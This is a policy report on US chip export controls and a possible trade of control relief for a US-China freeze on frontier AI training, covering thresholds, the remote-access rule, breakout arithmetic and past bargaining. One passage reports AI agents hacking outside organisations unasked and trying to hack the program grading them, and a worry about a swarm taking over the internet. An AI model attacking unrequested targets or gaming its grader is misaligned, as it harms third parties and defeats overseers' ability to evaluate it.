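# Easing US chip export controls in exchange for a freeze on frontier AI

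## US chip export controls and proposals to freeze frontier AI

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and to the machines that make them. The restrictions have grown to cover the memory those chips need and, from November 2026, chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. During 2026, people inside the leading American AI companies began asking governments to slow down frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. A slowdown without China would leave Chinese developers free to catch up, so its advocates need to offer Beijing a reason to join. In one possible deal, Washington would ease the chip controls and both countries would stop training models above an agreed level.

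### Why compute matters

Training a large AI model and running it for users both rely on multiplying very large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they carry out many multiplications at once. Most AI developers buy theirs from the American company Nvidia. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the chips' speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work, doubled about every 1.43 years. The computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months, so better chips supply only part of the growth. To stay at the frontier, a developer must also buy more chips or run them for longer. At those rates, the developer needs roughly 1.4 to 2.5 times as much chip time each year as the year before.

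The number of chips a country can get matters as much as the quality of each one. It matters after training as well, since a firm with few chips can serve few users however good its model is. Chips are physical objects from a small number of factories, so a government can count them and stop them at a border, which it can't do with an algorithm. This makes compute, short for computing power, the obvious thing to control, whether the aim is to hold back a rival or everyone.

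### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, does not ban AI chips outright. It lists chips by performance, and a seller needs a licence to ship a listed chip to a restricted destination. The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo and colleagues give as:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

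Here MAC_TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. The factor of 2 is there because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

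The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips carrying at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, near copies of its restricted chips with slower links. A year later, BIS dropped the link-speed condition in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The criteria now cover any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the area of silicon) of at least 5.92. The density test means a manufacturer gains nothing by selling the same silicon in smaller pieces. A further band for mid-range chips starts at a TPP of 2,400, or lower for dense chips. Nvidia's H20, designed mainly for export, has a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold.

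The best chip on sale in the United States in 2025, Nvidia's B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. In December 2025 Washington allowed sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved customers in return for a 25 per cent fee. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this reduced the gap to 3.54 times. These ratios compare the peak speed of single chips. They don't account for memory or for the number of chips sold, which Washington limits separately. Licence conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 limit a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume it ships to customers in the United States for use there.

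The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips close to the processor. BIS added it in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, and memory speed in Nvidia's chips has doubled only about every three years, roughly half the pace of arithmetic speed. The limit is based on the memory's bandwidth per square millimetre. The old HBM2 standard is generally allowed, and everything newer needs a licence. Chinese memory makers already produce HBM2 and had announced plans to ship the next full generation, HBM3, by 2026. The control mainly affects Chinese chip designers, because finished American chips come with their memory installed and are subject to the chip thresholds instead.

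US export controls have covered chipmaking tools since October 2022, and the December 2024 rule added more of them. These tools print, etch and inspect advanced chips, and American, Dutch and Japanese firms make the most important ones. Controls on tools work slowly. A Chinese factory without them can still make chips on older equipment, but it makes fewer and wastes more, so the effect appears years later as lost production. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law also applies to products made abroad with certain American technology. Without that rule, US chip controls as a whole would be close to useless, since most of the chips in question are made in Taiwan.

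A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign factory, or foundry, to make it. BIS addressed this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. If a foundry receives an advanced design from a company outside BIS's approved and authorised groups, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip and needs a licence to ship it unless it can show otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the foundry, which knows more about the chip than customs officers do but also has a financial interest in filling the order.

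Some controls apply to particular buyers rather than products. The Entity List names foreign companies to which nobody may sell specified American goods, and often any American goods, without a licence. In September 2025 BIS extended such restrictions to unlisted affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended that change in November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

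BIS once tried to combine these controls into a single worldwide system. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips, and it added a control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and several US allies protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

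### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

None of these layers stopped a Chinese company from renting computing power. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer who could not buy a listed chip could legally use thousands of them in Malaysia, as long as the hardware stayed there. BIS left this large gap open for years, although the controls were supposed to limit compute.

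On 16 November 2026, BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it became binding before BIS took comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the term in earlier rules. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips "to train advanced SI models".

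The central provision is a licence requirement that applies worldwide. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a listed chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5, the list of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so the rule covers a Chinese firm's Singaporean subsidiary.

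"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, already counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues report are consistent with this figure.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold with about 760 H200-class chips, or about 215 B300s, which each have 3.54 times the TPP. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s for the models that made it famous. An H800 does this kind of arithmetic about as fast as an H200, so the threshold is well under half of what DeepSeek reportedly used. A university group or a modest business could stay below it, but anyone hoping to train a frontier model could not.

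Several provisions deal with the obvious ways around it:

- An operator can't split a customer's work among several sites, because data centres that share resources as a unified whole count together.
- The requirement also applies when a data centre that already has its chips later turns them over to Chinese customers, even if the operator had no part in the original sale.
- Listed American chips inside a foreign-made server still count, however small their share of its value.

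The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. Otherwise, the licence requirement depends on the amount of compute, regardless of how the customer uses it. A data centre that only runs finished models for a Chinese company needs a licence, just as one that trains them does. The rule is therefore much broader than its declared purpose, which concerns training. This matters for any trade against a freeze, because a freeze would restrict training but still allow existing models to run.

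Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threatens their future chip supply more than the chips they already have, but operators that expect to replace their hardware every few years will take it seriously. BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier such deployments, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable.

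The rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that someone will pass them on. The Commerce Secretary can add further countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a worse standing in the US export control system, and companies may be added to the Entity List. The rule also tightens the foundry presumption by giving chip designers in countries that face a licence requirement fewer ways to show that their chip is harmless.

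BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority to skip the usual notice and comment, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Presumably it could also skip them when easing controls, and so loosen the rules as quickly as it can tighten them, which can take three days. That speed would help a negotiator, but it would make a deal less dependable for anyone relying on it.

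*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, identifies a remaining gap in the controls: a Chinese company may still build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. It also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has ended up in China. Part of the evidence is public trade data. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China, because China logs where goods were made and Taiwan logs where it sent them. The difference shows a great deal of trade through third countries, but it does not by itself show that the servers held AI chips, because the customs category includes ordinary servers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman infer the AI share from prices of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which is reasonable. The 1.5-gigawatt total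 rests largely on the firm's own supply-chain data, so it is best taken as a sign that smuggling is large.

### What a freeze would be

A freeze is an agreed halt to training AI models above a set level, which might be an amount of compute per training run or a score on tests of dangerous abilities. Developers could still train models below that level and run the models they already had. Chips would therefore keep much of their value during a freeze, and a country short of them would still want more.

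Pacing is an agreed limit on how fast frontier AI improves, short of a halt. It is easily confused with a freeze, partly because politicians tend to call both a "pause". A freeze prevents anyone from training a better model until the agreement ends or the parties raise the permitted level, while pacing only delays the better model, perhaps until outsiders have checked the previous one. To enforce a freeze, the parties have to find out whether anyone is conducting a forbidden training run, which is more or less a yes-or-no question. Pacing requires them to agree on what counts as too fast, and then to keep measuring progress at companies that are reluctant to disclose their work.

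Nearly all of the prominent calls in 2026 were for pacing. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development could speed up until people can no longer understand or control the systems it produces. They urged the US government to back international efforts to pace the automated development of AI, meaning the use of AI systems to build their successors, but did not define how pacing would work. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, a September 2026 report from the think tank Center for American Progress, describes the letter and what followed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote of coordinating to slow future development as needed.

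In July 2026 each company disclosed that its internal models had hacked outside organisations. Both stopped training their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training, but neither adopted a formal pause.

The fullest statement came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he thought calls to slow down made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the OpenAI incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident did little harm, but Amodei worries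 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

He says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, a step Anthropic immediately committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where competition law is an obstacle. Coordination with authoritarian governments comes last, "to the extent this is possible", and he expects verification to be hard. He also expects pacing to preserve the American lead in AI, which might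 not appeal to Chinese officials.

These appeals rarely treat chip controls as something to trade. The Center for American Progress proposed five results for the US-China talks on AI planned for September 2026, including an emergency "AI red phone" and a shared definition of a genuine security threat, but not an easing of the controls. It advised keeping Chinese complaints about the controls and American complaints about the copying of US models from taking up the whole meeting. That may be sensible for a first conversation about loss of control over AI, but it leaves out much of what reaching a freeze would require, because Beijing regards the controls as an attempt to hold back China's development and would be agreeing to stop while behind the United States.

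As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement to freeze or pace frontier AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Washington had chosen to lead its side in the September talks, dismissed the idea on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken at face value, his objection is to pausing without China, so it might weaken if Beijing had a reason to agree, though he might have raised a different objection.

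## Whether the controls would lock in the American lead during a freeze

Bessent said that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't. Chinese officials have a plausible reason to refuse, and much of it concerns chips. In China, calls for a slowdown have come across as an American attempt to keep its edge, according to Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. Spelled out, the suspicion becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

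1. A freeze stops models from improving, but it doesn't stop the build-up of chips.
2. The controls keep China's build-up smaller than America's.
3. The compute that each side holds when the freeze ends, or when someone breaks it, decides who leads next.
4. No state signs a deal that makes it permanently second.
5. So Beijing would demand relief from the controls.

An arrangement locks in a lead if it stops the follower from catching up. The American lead could be in models or in computing capacity. A freeze would preserve the gap in models, which depends on what each side has already trained. The export controls preserve the gap in capacity, or at least keep it from closing, by limiting how many advanced chips China can add. Easing the controls would narrow the capacity gap but would not directly change the gap in models.

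### Chips pile up while models stand still

The first premise is the easiest to accept, since developers would still want chips to run the models they already had. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading and a following country in which compute doubles every six months. After a three-year pause, each side has 64 times the compute it started with. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and policy proposals, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if a deal collapsed, he expects the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. His group's blog post *How to pace the US frontier* calls this spare capacity "dry tinder".

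The chip build-up might slow if models stopped improving. Companies buy chips partly because they expect next year's model to earn more than this year's, and investors could lose patience. But Kokotajlo thinks that today's models, even if frozen, would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did, which suggests plenty of demand for running them. 64-fold growth in three years is probably too high for a freeze at today's levels, but some growth seems very likely.

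The other half of the premise, that models stop improving, is less certain. Many proposals limit the compute used in a training run, but Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under such a limit. This makes lock-in worse for China, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and a country with ten times the chips can run many more experiments that each stay below the limit. A known end date adds to the problem, because developers can use the last months to prepare for the restart. The AI Futures Project also warns that companies could generate training data during a pause and save it for later. To prevent all this, an agreement would have to restrict research as well as training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement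 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

### How far the controls hold China back

The evidence for the second premise is good for the next year or two and thin after that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Nvidia's output with that of Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. It makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei, which it credits with 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates, and four million in 2027. Even on those assumptions, Huawei would produce about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia keeps improving its chips and making more of them.

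In written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that limited capital, as well as the controls, holds back Chinese developers, especially start-ups. Even Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, planned to spend only a little over $53 billion on AI across three years. If capital is the tighter limit, lifting the controls would bring in fewer chips than is assumed in the lock-in argument. The Chinese government could make up some of the shortfall, so the lack of capital weakens that assumption but doesn't refute it.

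A bigger problem is that a long freeze would give Chinese chipmakers years to improve. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* credits the Biden-era controls with "turbocharging" China's drive to make its own technology. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is convincing about 2027, but it is a poor guide to Chinese production during a later freeze. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of a US-China deal, the pause begins in the mid-2030s and lasts about five years.

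The controls also don't guarantee any particular ratio of American to Chinese compute. The gap can widen as American chips improve if the performance limit stays fixed, but not if the limit rises with them. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes that the January 2026 rules on H200 sales, which tie Chinese purchases to American ones, don't protect the American advantage in total compute. The second premise is therefore partly a guess about future American policy, which a Chinese negotiator would also have to make.

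### How compute turns into breakout time

Breakout means leaving a freeze, openly or in secret, and resuming frontier training. Suppose that a new model needs a training run of F operations, and that a country can carry out C operations a second on that run. It will finish after T seconds, where

T = F ÷ C

If both countries attempt the same run, F cancels out when we divide one time by the other:

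T(China) ÷ T(US) = C(US) ÷ C(China)

Breakout time is inversely proportional to compute, so a country with a tenth of the compute takes ten times as long to break out.

Suppose the United States has 1,000,000 chips available for the run and China has 100,000. These round figures are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose also that each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half the H200's theoretical peak, since real training runs never reach the peak.

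| Size of the run (operations) | Time with 100,000 chips | Time with 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10²⁷ | 231 days | 23 days |
| 10²⁸ | 6.3 years | 231 days |

In the middle row, the American head start is 208 days, but it would shrink as both countries added chips during the freeze. If both doubled their chips, both times would halve and the head start would fall to 104 days, although the ratio would still be ten to one. If both had ten times as many chips, the head start would be about three weeks, so the first model above the old limit might appear in both countries at nearly the same time. The American advantage would show up later, when developers moved on to runs large enough to use all the new chips.

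The formula leaves out efficiency, coordination and secrecy, and each can change the answer a lot. If Chinese engineers needed only half as many operations to train the same model, the ratio of breakout times would fall from ten to five. The formula also treats each country's chips as one pool, but American chips belong to rival companies. If five companies held equal shares, each would have 200,000 chips, only twice as many as a Chinese government that pooled its country's chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists this difference in coordination as an objection to his own view that the American compute advantage is large enough for the US to pace the frontier.

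A secret breakout could use only the chips that inspectors don't know about. Kokotajlo's team thinks that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. If each side in the example could hide 1 per cent of its chips, the middle run would take the United States more than six years and China more than sixty. The national compute ratio therefore matters mostly in an open breakout or when the freeze ends.

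Developing a new model also takes research before the long training run. Doubling a lab's chips doesn't double the speed of that research, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast. Gan similarly assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed. By either rule, a lab with ten times as many chips would do research roughly three times as fast.

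### Catching up and pulling ahead

Who leads next depends on where the race starts, which the third premise doesn't take into account. A follower can copy the leader, and Chinese companies learn from American ones by using their algorithms and by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped alone.

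Gan's model shows why catching up takes longer than the lead itself. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while copying closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. In the simplest version, with constant research speed, the catch-up time is

T* = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)

where G is the gap in capability when the leader halts, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, and the follower slows down. If copying starts out about four times as fast as the follower's own research, a lead of six months becomes a catch-up time of twelve.

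Chips have a modest effect on this. In Gan's full model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, adds only 1.3 months to the twelve months, while halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months. Locking down algorithms and model outputs would therefore do more to keep China from reaching the present American frontier than slowing the growth in its chips.

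During a mutual pause, the gap in models stays the same, but the follower keeps accumulating chips, so a secret breakout would succeed faster the later it began. The catch-up time falls from 12 months for a breakout at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months at the start, without copying. Easing the controls in exchange for a freeze would remove a Chinese grievance by narrowing the gap in capacity, but it would also leave the United States less time to notice a breakout and respond.

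Pulling ahead differs from catching up because a follower that has passed the frontier has nobody left to copy. Gan works through an extreme case in which the follower breaks the freeze on the first day and the leader stays frozen for the full 36 months. The follower passes the frozen American frontier, but the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It does so less than four months after restarting, because it has 36 months of new chips and much faster research. The example puts the follower's own research at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. That figure comes from fitting the model to an assumed lag, not from counting chips, so the result is best taken as an illustration. It does support a narrower version of the third premise, that compute strongly affects who gets furthest but has less effect on who first passes the frozen frontier.

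A gap in capacity would also matter long before any breakout. Parrack puts American AI compute at about nine times China's and argues that, even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. That advantage would begin on the first day of a freeze. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that it would translate so directly into power, because a country still has to build drones, mine minerals and train engineers, and China might use weaker systems in more factories. He is right to question how much nine times the compute is worth, but a Chinese planner would still rather have the chips.

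### Three kinds of freeze

How much lock-in there is depends on what the freeze forbids.

| Kind of freeze | Gap in models | Gap in capacity | What relief would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap that China can still reach | Closes as China trains up to the cap | The controls hold it open | China reaches the cap sooner and runs more AI |
| A halt at today's levels | The freeze fixes it | The controls hold it open | China runs more AI and restarts in a stronger position |
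| A halt that also stops data-centre building | The freeze fixes it | The freeze fixes it | Very little |

If the freeze sets a cap that China can still reach, American developers wait there while Chinese developers catch up, and only the export controls can slow the Chinese developers down. At present the controls may not slow them much, because a single training run uses only a fraction of a country's chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had enough chips to match the largest American clusters, which had about 100,000 GPUs. It said China might keep up as those clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000, but projected that a single frontier model would need millions by 2030.

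Whether China can reach a cap depends partly on the controls. With 100,000 chips, China would reach a cap of 10²⁷ operations in under eight months, but a cap of 10²⁸ would take more than six years. The higher cap would in effect be a halt for China while the United States went on training, even though the treaty would set the same limit for both countries. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for either a lower cap or more chips.

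A very low cap on training runs would erode the American lead. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. A developer with 100,000 chips could finish the largest permitted run in an afternoon, so having a million would hardly help with any one model. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They would put nearly all chips under monitoring to stop the country with more chips from using its spare ones for forbidden research.

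The lock-in argument is strongest if the freeze halts training at today's levels. Each country would keep the models it has and train nothing better, so China would stay a few months behind for as long as the halt lasted. The freeze itself would preserve this gap, and lifting every export control would not change that, because Chinese developers could not legally use the new chips to train a better model. Easing the controls would compensate China for being second, but would not let it catch up. If Chinese leaders care mainly about rank, they should ask for permission to train up to the American level, which would turn the halt into a cap they can reach.

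If the freeze also stopped data-centre construction, the chip controls would have little effect. A Chinese company could buy as many Nvidia chips as it liked but could install them only as replacements for old ones. Both gaps would stay as they were on the day of signing, so the parties would argue over the starting point instead, and Beijing would want a higher building allowance more than export licences. The parties would also have to limit chip stockpiles, because a country with chips in a warehouse could restart quickly. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

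In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter who had worked on the project favoured heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve, and guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Models would still get better, so this isn't strictly a freeze. China would also have reason to dislike it, because the country with more chips would benefit more from each new algorithm.

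Kokotajlo's plan lets both sides keep adding chips, but each could destroy the other's new chips if the deal collapsed. It could use a remote kill switch or attack data centres that the other had agreed to put in third countries. The race would then restart from roughly where it stopped. China could therefore buy American chips and run AI on them under the deal, but could not use them in a new race, which would answer a large part of the American case against easing the controls. Both governments would also have to trust that the switches worked.

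### Whether Beijing would refuse to be second

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the premise that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. alesziegler, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this premise at greater length. He argues that China's government sees its historical purpose as catching up with the powers that exploited the country when it was technologically backward, and that it has decades of evidence that it can. He expects it to accept only an equal ceiling, and suggests that the United States and the Soviet Union may have signed nuclear arms treaties only once their arsenals were roughly level. If so, the controls could make both sides less willing to agree to a deal, because they antagonise Beijing and, if they work, enlarge the lead that Washington would have to give up.

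Some states have accepted arms agreements that kept them behind others. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the agreements that Finke surveys, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could keep. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of the world's countries promised never to build the nuclear weapons that five others already had. But these examples give only limited reason to expect China to accept a freeze that keeps it behind. Many of the non-nuclear countries had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, and they got help with civil nuclear power in return. Japan is a closer match for China because it was a rising power with ambitions of its own, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty.

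Gan's model gives a similar result. It assigns each country a share of control over how AI turns out, and a pause preserves those shares. With equal shares, the pause can hold for about 19 months before deterring cheating requires more monitoring than both sides will accept. With a split of 55 to 45 in the leader's favour it holds for about 11 months, and at 60 to 40 for about three. The follower still prefers a pause that both sides keep to a race. Putting a 40 per cent share into Gan's formulas gives it a payoff of 2.14 from the pause and 0.76 from the race, before subtracting the burden of monitoring. But a follower with a smaller share has less to protect, so a breakout is more tempting. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the exact numbers of months mean little. The pattern suggests replacing the fourth premise with the weaker and more believable claim that a rising power may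 sign an unequal deal but probably won't keep it for long.

The premise also depends on second place being permanent. A two-year freeze with a firm end date would make the follower permanently second only if the leader used those two years to build an advantage that the follower couldn't overcome. In that case, the gap in capacity would make second place permanent, which is the best reason to think Beijing would bring up the export controls.

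Even then, Beijing could ask for a higher cap, a shorter freeze or access to American research instead of relief from the controls. It could also respond to a growing American lead by moving against Taiwan or sabotaging American projects. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders might do either if they thought American companies were close to AI that matches people at most tasks.

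Some designs for a freeze need export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes them among the ways to stop dangerous training runs, and so do Scher and colleagues. A complete repeal would remove that tool, but selling chips to China for use in inspected data centres would leave it in place, and the same controls could still apply to countries outside the agreement.

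### Why Beijing might sign without relief

A freeze at a level China can reach would be a good deal for China even if every export control stayed in place. China would close the gap in models while the Americans waited, and it would give up only the chance to go beyond a level it hadn't yet reached. To Washington, this looks like losing the lead rather than locking it in. On 26 September 2026 Trump said that people who want to put brakes on AI would "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot", according to an Al Jazeera report, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, expects AI rules to hurt the United States more than China, because it thinks China takes the benefits of agreements and uses its power to avoid the obligations. An American negotiator could reasonably say that letting China catch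 up is already a large concession, and that easing the controls would be a second one.

Beijing could also sign because it fears falling further behind without a freeze. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that this danger drives China's AI priorities more than the danger of AI itself, and concludes that Washington should tighten the controls. But a freeze would at least stop the gap in models from growing. If Chinese leaders expect AI to speed up its own development, and expect the country with more chips to benefit most, they might prefer a freeze that keeps them a few months behind for several years.

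No one designed the controls around a freeze, either. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the October 2022 rules to a strategy of advancing AI at home while slowing China down, and Anthropic defends them today as a way to keep America ahead. China would face the controls whether or not it signed a freeze, so it can't fairly blame the freeze for all of their effects.

This is the best objection to the lock-in argument, but it overlooks how Chinese developers make up for some of their missing chips in an open race. They distill American models and borrow American algorithms, which has kept them within months of the frontier. A halt at today's levels would stop them from training better models that way and leave the chip shortage in place. Without relief from the export controls, a halt would put China in a worse position against the United States than racing does, and its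 leaders would have reason to reject it unless they expect the race to widen the gap anyway or think racing is too dangerous for everyone.

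## How chip controls have been bargained over since 2025

Washington has already traded relief from export controls more than once, and Beijing could ask for it in return for a freeze. Since April 2025 the Trump administration has licensed two Nvidia chips that US rules had blocked, and has suspended a rule that affected thousands of Chinese companies. In return it wanted rare earths (metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and other products), farm purchases, a calmer trade relationship and a share of Nvidia's sales.

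| Episode | What Washington gave | What it got | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 chip, April to August 2025 | Licences for a chip it had blocked in April | More rare-earth exports, by US officials' account, and a promised 15 per cent of revenue | Few sales |
| Truce, October 2025 | A one-year suspension of the affiliates rule, and lower tariffs | A pause in new rare-earth controls and in the gallium ban, and farm purchases | US complaints about slow rare-earth deliveries |
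| H200 chip, December 2025 | Licences for a much stronger chip | 25 per cent of sales, with no announced Chinese concession | Chinese customs blocked the chips |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | No announced chip relief | Farm and aircraft purchases | Talk of AI safety, but no agreement |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Two more months of the truce | Two more months of the truce, and coal purchases | An AI incident channel |
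| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | No chip relief, days after tightening the controls | A six-week extension of the minerals suspension | A January deadline for both sides |

### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement was in practice a ban, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and orders it had already placed.

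The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to lower their tariffs, but American officials soon complained that rare earths were still arriving too slowly. Washington then restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed in London to approve more rare-earth exports.

Soon afterwards, on 14 July, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the decision as part of the rare-earths deal, and Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip that the United States had used in Geneva and London. The decision may instead have come from lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had urged Trump to drop the ban, and from Lutnick's argument that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If so, Washington already wanted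 to allow the sales and called them a concession afterwards. Either way, two cabinet members presented a national security control as an item in a trade negotiation.

In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. This part of the bargain was between Washington and the two companies, and China gave nothing for it. It was also likely to raise little money, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October, which would make the government's share about $7.5 million.

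### The truce of October 2025

The next trade began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. China responded on 9 October with a far wider licensing system for rare earths, which would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Trump then threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and both sides agreed to hold off on these measures for a year.

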